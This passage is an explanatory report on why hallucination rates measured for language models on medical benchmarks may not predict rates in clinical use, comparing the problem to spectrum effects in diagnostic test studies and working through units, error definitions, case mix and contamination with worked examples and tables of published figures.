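# Why hallucination rates measured on benchmarks may not hold in clinical use

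## What is a hallucination rate, and what can studies of diagnostic tests teach about it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Clinics use these models mostly for paperwork. A model can turn a recorded consultation into a draft visit note, which the clinician corrects and signs. It can also summarize a long patient record. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, describes a system that writes admission summaries for people with heart failure and links key details to the source documents. Patients, relatives and clinicians also ask models questions.

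A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or not supported by its source. It usually reads as smoothly as correct text. A hallucination rate is the share of units that contain a hallucination, where a unit may be a claim, a sentence, a document or a whole patient encounter. Most published rates come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, or from records that researchers selected. A hospital needs to know the rate in deployment, meaning routine use of one particular system by its own staff on its own patients. The benchmark rate may be a poor guide to that rate. Medicine has long had a similar problem with blood tests and scans, which have often performed better in studies than in the clinic.

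### Two kinds of hallucination, and omissions

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates. This definition covers two different kinds of error, and the paper gives examples of both. In one, a model recommends tetracycline for a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has suspected Lyme disease. Amoxicillin is the safe and effective choice in pregnancy, so the recommendation is medically wrong, and anyone with the right medical knowledge can see that without opening her chart. In the other, a clinical note records that a patient denied edema (swelling from trapped fluid, anywhere in the body), and the model's summary changes this to leg swelling. Only someone with the original note can catch the change. A busy physician might well accept the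 summary, and the measured hallucination rate depends partly on whether a study counts such changes as hallucinations.

Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls these failures of factuality and of faithfulness. Either can occur without the other. If a summary repeats a penicillin allergy that the chart lists by mistake, it is faithful but false. A visit note that says the patient has never smoked, when nobody asked, is unfaithful even if that is true.

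An omission is a different failure, in which relevant content from the source is missing from the output. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted both hallucinations and omissions. They ran 25 mock primary-care consultations through 18 experimental set-ups, nearly all built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to produce 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for evidence in the transcript, then checked the transcript for clinically relevant sentences missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

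Those percentages have different denominators, since hallucinations are measured against sentences in the note and omissions against sentences in the transcript. A transcript had about 110 sentences and a note about 29, so there were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, even though the omission rate was only a little over twice as high. Hallucinations were more often serious. The doctors judged 44% of them to be major, meaning that they could change diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 17% of the omissions. Reducing one type of error can also increase the other, as when one change of instructions cut omissions but slightly raised hallucinations, most of them minor. A model that writes almost nothing will hardly ever hallucinate, so a low hallucination rate on its own can make a terse system look better than it is.

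### How a diagnostic study works

A study of a diagnostic test gives the test to a group of people and compares each result with a reference standard, a procedure whose result the researchers treat as the truth (a biopsy, say, or a bacterial culture). *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a made-up example. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with upper respiratory symptoms, about 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. In one published report, the test had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. For 1,000 such patients, those figures would give the following results.

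| | Infection present | Infection absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Test negative | 28 | 828 | 856 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition, here 100 in 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive (72 of 100), and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative (828 of 900). Both come from reading down a column. The doctor has a test result and wants to know whether the patient is infected, so she has to read across a row. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is 72 of 144, or 50%. It is this low mainly because uninfected patients outnumber infected ones nine to one. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, is 828 of 856, or about 97%.

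The doctor in the example has a second report on the same test, which gives 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. With those figures and the same 10% prevalence, a positive result would be right 78% of the time. The arithmetic in both reports could be correct. The second report's higher figures came from comparing 40 patients with bacterial infections from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people attending the orthopaedic clinic, few of whom would resemble a patient with a borderline throat infection. A test's measured performance changes when the mix of people changes, which is called the spectrum effect. It used to be called spectrum bias, but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "effect" because the variation is inherent in testing different groups.

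### The question Ransohoff and Feinstein asked

The idea goes back to Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*. They reviewed a series of the original investigations to learn why so many tests had "proved to be valueless after optimistic introduction into medical practice". They found two main faults. Some studies had included too narrow a range of sick or healthy patients. Others had not kept the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis, so knowledge of one could influence the other and inflate the agreement between them.

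Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) was one of their two main examples; the other was the nitro-blue tetrazolium test. *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer*, a review in the journal *Oncology*, recounts that Gold and Freedman described CEA in 1965 as a substance present in colon cancers and in fetal colon but absent from the normal adult colon. A blood test followed in 1969. How accurate the test appears depends heavily on which patients are tested. In one series of 358 patients facing surgery for colon cancer, CEA was high in 65% of those with stage IV disease and in 4% of those with stage I. A study consisting mostly of advanced cancers will therefore make CEA look useful for screening, which is meant to find early ones.

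Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, had already tried the CEA test on ordinary people. They tested the blood of 956 older residents of Busselton, Western Australia, and followed their health records for four years. Of the 44 who tested positive, six died of a cancer associated with CEA. Of the 912 who tested negative, 18 developed one. The test had therefore picked out six of the 24 people with these cancers, and they concluded that screening by CEA alone should wait for a better assay.

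Medical researchers have been slow to learn this. *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 meta-analysis, still lists spectrum bias as a limitation, because the controls were healthy people in some of the pooled studies and patients with benign bowel disease in others.

### Where the language model fits

A hallucination rate is the share of all sentences (or notes, or claims) that contain an error, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table above. It is a prevalence, with sentences in place of patients and hallucinations in place of the disease. The language model can be treated as the diagnostic test when it gives a yes-or-no answer to a question with a known answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, but not when it writes a visit note.

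In this comparison, the diagnostic test is the checker, which is any person or program that labels an output as containing an error or not, such as a physician or a second language model. A "positive" result means "error present". The checker's sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of error-free outputs that it leaves unflagged. The reference standard might be the judgment of two physicians who read the whole chart.

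Suppose the table described 1,000 sentences from a model, 100 of them with hallucinations, and a checker with the same sensitivity and specificity as the infection test. The checker would flag 144 sentences, half of which would contain no hallucinations. Counting every flag as an error would give a rate of 14.4% when the true rate was 10%. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the doctors served as both the test and the reference standard. That is sensible on a limited budget, but it leaves no way to tell how many errors both readers missed.

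Spectrum problems can therefore enter in two ways, the first of which is through the cases that the model receives. A short consultation about one complaint gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake than a long one with an interpreter and eleven medicines. This is a change in the prevalence of hallucinations, and diagnostic researchers usually reserve "spectrum effect" for changes in sensitivity and specificity, so this use of the term is slightly loose. But the cause is much the same, because researchers who pick clear-cut patients for a diagnostic study, like those who pick clean transcripts for a benchmark, end up with a sample that is easier than the cases seen in the clinic.

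Spectrum problems also come from the errors that the checker is given. Kim and colleagues give the example of a recommendation for "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist. A pharmacist would notice that name at once, but the swap of leg swelling for edema is much easier to miss. Researchers who test a checker mainly on errors like Penmerol will measure a high sensitivity that does not hold for errors like the swelling.

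The two effects can also cancel out. In an invented example, a checker raises no false alarms. On easy cases, 2% of sentences contain a hallucination and the checker catches 90% of those sentences, so the measured rate is 1.8%. On hard cases, 4% of sentences contain a hallucination, but the errors are subtler and the checker catches only 45%, so the measured rate is again 1.8%. A hospital could not use its dashboard to distinguish the two situations.

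The other fault that Ransohoff and Feinstein identified also applies to hallucination rates, since a physician who reads the model's summary before the chart may look for confirmation of the summary. A related problem, verification bias, also applies. It arises when the checked outputs differ systematically from the unchecked ones.

The analogy with diagnostic tests is imperfect in at least two ways. First, a diagnostic study can count patients, but a note is free text, and somebody has to decide how to divide it into units before counting errors. One sentence can contain two errors, or a statement that is false only when read with the next sentence. Second, a software company can change a model or its instructions overnight, whereas manufacturers do not normally change a blood test that quickly. Such changes can greatly affect the number of hallucinations. On the same 25 consultations, with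 the same version of GPT-4, Asgari and colleagues counted 3 hallucinations under one set-up and 54 under another. The set-up with 54 had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, a step that might be expected to reduce errors.

### The six parts of a target rate

*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* criticizes the usual definition of sensitivity for not specifying whether "people who have the disease" means the people in one sample, in one country or in the whole world. A hallucination rate is underspecified in the same way and in several others. Defining the target rate, which is the quantity a study is meant to estimate, takes six decisions. The right-hand column applies them to the 1.47% figure.

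| Part | What it fixes | In the study by Asgari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, instructions, surrounding software | One version of GPT-4, pooled over many set-ups |
| Users | Who works with the system, and whether they edit its text | None; doctors graded the notes as reviewers |
| Cases | Which patients and encounters | 25 mock primary-care consultations, used again in each set-up |
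| Unit | What the percentage is a share of | Sentences in the note |
| Kind of error | False or unsupported, and how serious | Unsupported by the transcript, major and minor together |
| Period | The dates for which the rate should hold | No period of clinical use |

The paper is explicit, but its pooled figure combines 18 set-ups, so it does not describe any single product. The set-ups include discarded prompts, a round in which the model revised a deliberately bad note, and another in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves.

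Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its note-writing product has "a 2% hallucination rate". The product's name partly identifies the system, and the word "hallucination" partly identifies the kind of error, but nothing else is specified. If the unit is the note, a hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day can expect 20 with a hallucination in them. If the unit is the sentence, and notes have 29 sentences, the average in the study above, the hospital can expect about 440 notes with at least one hallucination, assuming that errors occur independently. Errors probably cluster in some notes, which would lower the number but is unlikely to bring it down to 20.

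A hallucination rate also depends on which errors are counted. Asgari and colleagues reported 1.47%, but would have reported 0.65% from the same notes if they had counted only major hallucinations. It also matters whether the rate was measured in raw drafts or in notes that a clinician had already read, corrected and signed. Given these differences, it is unsurprising that published rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for such studies, quotes this range from an earlier review.

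A hospital could ask a question specific enough for a study to answer. For example, its general medical wards might have used version 3 of the product to write discharge summaries between March and June. The hospital could ask what share of the signed summaries contain at least one statement that the chart does not support and could change a patient's treatment.

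## Why do published clinical rates range from about 1% to over 60%?

The lowest published rate, 1.47%, is the percentage of sentences that contained a hallucination. The rates of 60% and more in the studies below are percentages of whole answers, and researchers designed some of the questions to provoke mistakes. Differences like these explain much of the spread. Two of the studies used the same version of the same model, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much.

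### Notes, summaries and planted errors

Asgari and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to draft visit notes, and a sentence-by-sentence check of those notes gave the 1.47% rate. The 50 doctors recruited for the check received £5 per note and used software that highlighted the transcript sentences closest to the one under review. Of the 191 hallucinated sentences, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, in which the note denies a clinically relevant fact. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and their first prompts came from the company's product.

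In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 on real records. They drew 100 visits at random from 202,059 at the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. All the patients had gone home rather than being admitted, and the team had excluded notes too long for GPT-3.5, an older model they also tested. GPT-4 turned each clinician's note, typically about 800 words, into a discharge summary of about 235 words. Two emergency physicians in training compared each summary with the note, section by section, and found at least one hallucination in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and 64% of GPT-3.5's.

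Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), at Mount Sinai in New York, instead tested whether a model will go along with a false statement in its prompt. Their paper, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, used 300 fictional cases, each containing one invented medical detail, such as "renal stormblood rebound echo" (quoted in HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). They counted a hallucination if a model elaborated on the invented detail. The hallucination rate averaged 66% across six models and fell to 44% when the prompt included a caution. With the caution, the rate for the best model, GPT-4o (May 2024), fell from 53% to 23%.

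The group later ran a similar test on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in *New Model, Old Risks?* that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, a higher rate than GPT-4o's. With a single cautionary prompt, its rate was 7.67%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. A commercial product may well include such a caution, so a hospital choosing between the two models on the default figures could easily have picked the wrong one.

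### The figures side by side

Kim and colleagues used Med-HALT, a benchmark that combines medical reasoning questions with tests of recall, such as giving the web link for an article from its title. They report hallucination rates of around 60% for PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, two open models with extra medical training, and better results for newer general-purpose models. Med-HALT's main score awards one point for a right answer and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. A model that gets 20% of answers wrong therefore averages 0.75 points per question, which a reader could mistake for 75% accuracy or a 75% hallucination rate.

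In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write questions and answers from textbook paragraphs, and medically trained annotators checked the results. *HalluCXR* (2026) covers models that interpret chest X-rays. *RxScribe Bench* (September 2026) covers the newest models in this comparison, which read images of Indian outpatient prescriptions and fill in a set of fields.

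| Study | System and date | Cases | Unit | What counted as an error | Checked by or against | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 25 mock consultations, 18 set-ups | Sentence in the note | No support in the transcript | Two doctors, then a senior clinician | 1.47% |
| *RxScribe Bench* | GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 (all 2026) | Outpatient prescriptions | Field filled in | Fabricated entry | The prescription sheet | 8.91%, 14.75%, 16.38% |
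| Colelough and colleagues | Llama 70B (2024) | 5,543 textbook questions | Answer | False, unsupported, irrelevant or contrary to instructions | Medically trained annotators | 19.7% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 100 random emergency visits | Summary | Information absent from the note | Two emergency physicians in training | 42% |
| Kim and colleagues | PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca (2023) | Med-HALT questions | Answer | Wrong answer | Answer key | About 60% |
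| Omar and colleagues, six models | Including GPT-4o (May 2024) | 300 fictional cases | Answer | Elaborating on a planted detail | The planted detail | 66%; 44% with a caution |
| Omar and colleagues, follow-up | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Fictional cases | Answer | Adopting or elaborating on a planted detail | The planted detail | 65%; 7.67% with a caution |
| *HalluCXR* | GPT-5.1 (November 2025), Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), others | Chest X-rays | Answer | Mismatch in findings | Keyword matching | 61.9% to 82.3% |

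Newer models have superseded all of those in the table, including the ones from 2026, so none of these rates describes what a hospital would buy today. The rates are still useful for working out why they differ.

### From sentences to documents

Suppose that every sentence in a note has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, regardless of what is in the other sentences. The chance that one sentence is clean is then 0.9853, and the chance that all 30 sentences of a note are clean is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.64. The share of notes with at least one hallucination is the remainder:

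1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36, or 36%

If a model makes errors in about 1.5% of sentences, and the errors are independent, then about 14% of 10-sentence notes and 59% of 60-sentence notes contain at least one error. A vendor could therefore report anything from 1.5% to 59% for the same model, depending on whether it counts sentences or notes and how long the notes are.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, however, because errors cluster. If a model identifies the wrong knee as the painful one, the mistake may appear in the history, the assessment and the plan, which puts three hallucinated sentences in a single note. For a given number of hallucinated sentences, more clustering means fewer affected notes. In an extreme hypothetical case where hallucinations always come in threes, a sentence rate of 1.47% would affect only about 14% of 30-sentence notes.

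Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, so at most 42% of the notes could have contained one, if each was in a different note. If the sentences were spread independently across all the notes, about 35% would have contained at least one. But 54 of the 191 came from the 25 notes of a single set-up, an average of more than two per note, while the other 425 notes averaged about one for every three notes. Repeating the calculation separately for the two groups gives about 31% overall. Any clustering within individual notes would lower this figure further, and a hospital would have to count affected notes directly to find out by how much.

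A rate per summary can also be converted to a rate per sentence, with similar caution. A 235-word summary might have about 15 sentences. If 42% of such summaries contain a hallucination and errors are independent, about 3.6% of sentences do. This is still higher than 1.47%, but the two GPT-4 studies now differ by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 29. If errors cluster, the true sentence rate would be higher than 3.6%, since each affected summary would contain more of them.

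A hallucination rate can depend on whether repeated outputs are counted every time or only once. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports how often models invented codes when labelling text with SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical terms. In one setting, 19.34% of all the codes Claude Sonnet wrote did not exist, but the rate was 52.50% when each distinct code was counted once. Counting distinct codes gives a higher rate when real codes recur more often than invented ones. For example, if a model wrote the correct code for high blood pressure 80 times and 20 different invented codes once each, 20% of all its codes would be invented, but so would 20 of its 21 distinct codes. The share of all codes is more useful for estimating how many records will contain an invented code.

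### What counts as a hallucination

Williams and colleagues used a narrower definition of hallucination than this report does. They counted a statement as a hallucination only if its information was absent from the note, and put statements that contradicted the note in a separate category, "inaccuracy". GPT-4 had inaccuracies in 10% of summaries. Asgari and colleagues would have counted a contradiction, such as a negated symptom, as a hallucination. Combining the two categories would put the 42% rate somewhere between 42% and 52%, depending on how many summaries had both.

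Other features of the study pushed its rate up. The hospital had removed names and other identifying details from the records, and GPT-4's most common kind of hallucination, with 15 instances, was filling in the gaps. In one summary it replaced a redaction with "headache". A live record has no such gaps, so these errors would not occur in routine use. GPT-4 also added follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged and warnings about when to return to the emergency department. Many of these additions were medically appropriate, but they were not in the note.

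When the team excluded both the redaction errors and the invented follow-up and return advice, the share of summaries with no errors rose from 33% to 47%. The only errors in those 14 extra summaries must have been the excluded types of hallucination, so the hallucination rate would have been at most 28% instead of 42%. This correction is lenient, because an invented rheumatology appointment is a problem for whoever has to arrange it, even if the patient would benefit from one.

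Colelough and colleagues used a much broader definition of hallucination, which covers irrelevant content and failure to follow the instructions as well as false or unsupported statements. A correct answer in the wrong format might count. Their 19.7% is therefore hard to compare with a rate of unsupported statements, even when both rates use the same unit of analysis.

The same behaviour can count as a hallucination in the planted-detail studies but not in a faithfulness study. Suppose a patient mentions a disease that does not exist and the model writes it in the visit note. Asgari and colleagues would accept that sentence because the transcript supports it. Under the rule in the GPT-5 study, the model has hallucinated because it adopted an invented disease. Both rules are sensible for their purposes, since a scribe should record what the patient said and an adviser should question it.

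A rate measured with planted details also applies only to inputs that contain a false detail. To turn it into a rate for ordinary use, a hospital would need to know how often its own inputs contain such details. If 1 in 200 referral letters did, and the model elaborated on them 66% of the time, they would cause hallucinations in 0.33% of outputs, in addition to the model's other errors. False details in real records, such as an outdated medicine list, are also more believable than an invented "renal stormblood rebound echo", so a model might accept them more often.

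### How severity and omissions can reverse a ranking

Hospitals often want a rate so they can compare products, and the choice of which errors to count can change the products' ranking as well as their rates. In *RxScribe Bench*, GPT-5.6 made fewer fabrications in total (1,771) than Gemini 3.1 Pro (1,837) or Claude Opus 5 (2,211), but more in the medication fields (600, against 530 and 549). Someone who cares mainly about wrong drugs and doses would rank these three models differently from someone who counts all errors equally. A fourth model, Muse Spark 1.2, made the fewest fabrications by either measure.

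Counting only severe hallucinations can also widen the gap between models. *HalluCXR* used keyword matching to flag any hallucination and reported rates of 61.9% for the best model, BiomedCLIP, and 82.3% for the worst, Qwen2-VL. Under a language model's severity ratings, 36.4% of BiomedCLIP's outputs contained a hallucination with direct clinical impact, compared with 80.2% of Qwen2-VL's. Part of the change may be due to the switch from keyword matching to a language model.

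Researchers also disagree on what "severe" means. Asgari and colleagues counted any hallucination that could affect diagnosis or treatment as major. In the San Francisco study, Kornblith and colleagues (2025, *PLOS Digital Health*) reported an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7 across all errors, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level for potential permanent harm. Many errors that could change a treatment would never cause permanent harm, so these low scores don't show that the San Francisco summaries were safer.

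Omissions can reverse a ranking as well. Two of the best set-ups in the study by Asgari and colleagues produced these major errors in 25 notes each:

| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 8, free-text note | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Experiment 11, structured note | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Experiment 8 had one fewer hallucination but ten omissions against none, so it made far more errors in total. The difference in hallucinations could easily be chance, but the difference in omissions is harder to dismiss. The clinicians who wrote the notes for one of the other set-ups hallucinated slightly more than the model and omitted less, so whether the model does better than doctors depends on which kind of error a hospital counts.

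### How much of the spread is left

The two GPT-4 studies allow the best estimate because they used the same model version. Their headline rates differ by a factor of 29. Converting both to rates per sentence reduces the factor to about 2.4, assuming that the summaries had around 15 sentences and that errors were independent. Counting contradictions as hallucinations could raise it to about 3, while removing the redaction and follow-up errors could lower it to 1.5 or less. The unit of measurement therefore accounts for most of the difference, and definitions could account for much of the rest.

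The remaining factor of two or three is still large for a hospital, and several things could explain it. Summarizing emergency notes about real patients may be harder than writing up mock consultations, and one group of readers may have missed more errors than the other. The prompts also differed, and in the study by Asgari and colleagues, changes to the set-up alone shifted the count by a larger factor than this.

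Rates can also vary widely within one study, even when the model, unit and definition are fixed. Colelough and colleagues used seven question formats. Annotators raised 367 error flags on 855 list questions, or 43 per 100, but 82 on 812 "inverse" multi-step questions, or 10 per 100. A different mix of formats would change the overall rate of 19.7%, even with the same model.

Test prompts can also be chosen specifically because models fail on them. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a test set of 260 prompts, 131 of which were included because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinated on them every time. Those two models would therefore fail about half the set or more. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses or checking whether a newer model has fixed them, but the result is not a clinical rate, even after converting the unit.

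There is little direct evidence on how rates change between hospitals. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a review of 30 medical summarization studies found only two that had tested a system on data from institutions or populations not involved in its development.

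## How does the mix of cases change the measured rate?

If a model makes few mistakes on simple cases and many on hard ones, its measured hallucination rate depends on the study's case mix, meaning the proportions of easy, hard and unusual cases. The effect of case mix is easiest to see in a medical test with a numerical threshold.

### Why borderline cases matter most

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the spectrum effect with a simple model. Each person has a true value of some quantity, such as fasting blood glucose, and has the disease if that value reaches a threshold (7.0 mmol/L for diabetes). A test measures the value with some error, so people whose true value is close to the threshold are the most likely to be misclassified.

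Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L. The test will miss a person with a true value of 7.1 about 42% of the time, but will almost never miss someone at 9.0. If 10% of the people with diabetes in a study are at 7.1 and the rest are at 9.0, the sensitivity is 96%. If 60% are at 7.1, the same test has a sensitivity of 75%. Specificity depends in the same way on how many healthy people are just below the threshold.

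A test's measured accuracy depends on how many people are near the diagnostic threshold as well as on how many have the disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations, each with a disease prevalence of 20%. In the first, the true values followed a single bell curve, so many people were near the threshold, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the values formed two separate humps, so few people were near the threshold, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. Researchers can create the two-humped pattern by recruiting sick people from a hospital and healthy people from somewhere else. Similarly, a pregnancy test would appear more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, than in a wider community that includes women in the earliest stages of pregnancy.

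For the same reason, a positive result from the infection test described earlier seemed to be right 78% of the time on the hospital study's figures, but only 50% of the time on figures from the general population.

### How large the effect is for diagnostic tests

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, estimated how much weak study designs inflate a test's measured accuracy. They compared 218 tests from 184 studies using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A useless test has a ratio of 1. Studies that compared sick patients with a separate control group gave ratios three times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Studies in which researchers knew the test result when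 they interpreted the reference standard gave ratios 1.3 times as high as studies in which they didn't.

A threefold difference in the odds ratio is less dramatic than it sounds. If a test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, tripling the odds ratio makes them both look like 90%. At a prevalence of 10%, a positive result would then appear to be right 50% of the time, when the true figure is 37%. The two odds ratios for the invented infection test differ by a factor of about 35, so that example illustrates the mechanism well but not the typical size of the effect.

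Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a 2013 review of 23 meta-analyses, which found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about one in three. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. The review excluded studies with separately recruited controls, so these differences arose between more realistic groups of patients. In the meta-analysis of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% at the lowest prevalence to 98% at the highest. The rest of the meta-analyses showed no significant link, so a change of setting does not always matter, and it is hard to tell in advance when it will.

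Mulherin and Miller preferred the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" in a 2002 paper, and an example that Usher-Smith and colleagues cite shows why. A positive exercise test multiplied the odds of coronary disease by 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 but by only 3.8 in people with higher pressure, and both figures can be correct. *Spectrum bias*, a paper written from a family doctor's point of view, objects that studies tend to report a weighted average over a broad population, while the doctor needs the figure for the patient's subgroup.

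A hallucination rate can be accurate for a benchmark's cases but wrong as a forecast for a hospital with a different mix of cases.

### One hospital and three mixes

For a language model, the weighted average is:

overall rate = sum over case types of (share of cases × rate within type)

A hypothetical note-writing product produces at least one hallucination in 0.5% of notes on routine cases, 4% on complex cases and 15% on poorly documented cases, such as those where a patient's old records contradict each other. The table applies these rates to three sets of cases.

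| Case type | Rate within type | Share in the benchmark | Share in the hospital | Share in an adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.5% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Complex | 4% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Poorly documented | 15% | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| **Overall rate** | | **1.75%** | **4.8%** | **10.25%** |

The hospital's rate is (0.40 × 0.5%) + (0.40 × 4%) + (0.20 × 15%), or 0.2% + 1.6% + 3.0% = 4.8%. The model, its instructions and the definition of an error are the same in every column.

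A hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day and relies on the benchmark would expect about 18 notes with a hallucination but get 48. If it relied on the adversarial test, it would expect about 103 and might reject a product it would have found acceptable. The benchmark can also overestimate the rate. An outpatient clinic with 95% routine, 4% complex and 1% poorly documented cases would have a rate of about 0.8%, less than half the benchmark's.

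Poorly documented cases make up a fifth of the hospital's notes but account for 30 of the 48 notes that contain a hallucination. If the hospital has underestimated their share by five percentage points and overestimated the share of routine cases by the same amount, its true overall rate is 5.5%. The share of poorly documented cases may be the one the hospital knows least about, because few hospitals count them.

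The formula also limits how far the mix can shift the overall rate, which must lie between the lowest and highest rates for the individual types, here 0.5% and 15%. The mix would hardly matter for a model with rates of 3%, 4% and 5%.

A hospital that tracks only the overall rate can misread a change in it. Suppose an update lowers the three rates to 0.4%, 3.5% and 14%. The hospital then extends the product to its emergency department, which changes the mix to 30% routine, 40% complex and 30% poorly documented. The overall rate rises from 4.8% to 5.7%, even though the product has improved on every type of case.

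### Which way published evaluations lean

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) reviewed 519 studies. Only about one in 20 used real patient data, as Inside Precision Medicine reported, and most measured accuracy on medical examination questions. An examination question usually supplies all the relevant facts and has one right answer, so a set of them probably contains no poorly documented cases. But examiners like rare diseases, which could make their questions harder than typical family practice cases. The review is therefore better evidence that the mix of cases in most studies differs from a hospital's than that it is always too easy.

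A sample of real records can be unrepresentative too. The San Francisco study of discharge summaries left out the longest notes, which may well be the ones where a model makes the most mistakes.

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, gives an extreme example of how much the choice of questions can matter. Four small open models each answered 50 questions from each of three sources, which makes 200 answers per source:

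| Source | Type of question | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions | 93% |
| Natural Questions | Real Google searches | 74% |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice school science | 2.5% |

The average rate is 56.5% because each source supplied a third of the questions. With 80% school science and 10% from each of the other two, the same answers would average 18.7%. The models had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than those a hospital would use, so the rates themselves are of no clinical interest. The sources differ in format as well as difficulty, and a model that picks from a list has less room to invent something. The 2.5% rate on school science is surprisingly low for models of this size, and lenient scoring may explain part of it.

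Some test sets are deliberately difficult, such as the planted-detail vignettes in the previous section, each of which contains a trap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (the safety document that a company publishes with a model), reports hallucinations on three sets of prompts: difficult medical, legal and financial prompts; factual questions typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations; and conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. OpenAI states that the resulting rates do not reflect how common hallucinations are in ordinary use of its products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses user-flagged conversations, and warns that error rates on them should be much higher than in ordinary use.

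A hospital that took such a figure at face value would probably be too pessimistic, but it would not know how far to scale it down because OpenAI does not give a matching production rate.

### Questions that the model has seen before

A benchmark can also be too easy because its questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and found 13.8% online with the correct answer, including five of the nine anatomy questions.

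Six models answered 100 questions in their original wording and in a version that described the key subjects indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. It fell by almost 15 points for both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B but did not fall for GPT-4o. Some of the drop may be unrelated to memory, because an indirect description can make a question harder for anyone. GPT-4o also wrote the new versions, which may have helped it answer them.

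The effect on a measured rate depends on how much of the benchmark the model has seen. Suppose a model gets 5% of familiar questions wrong and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 13.8% of the benchmark is familiar, its measured error rate will be 17.9%, fairly close to the 20% it would have on new cases. In another test, Reddy and Karmakar masked a word or an answer option, asked the models to fill it in, and flagged an average of 72.5% of questions as possibly memorized. This figure is probably too high, because a model can sometimes guess a missing word without having seen the question. If 72.5% of the benchmark were familiar, the measured rate would be 9.1%, less than half the rate on new cases.

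Contamination, where test cases appear in a model's training data, can only make a benchmark's hallucination rate too low. Future patients' cases cannot be in that data, so contamination does not lower the rate in a hospital.

### Tests built from real queries and live traffic

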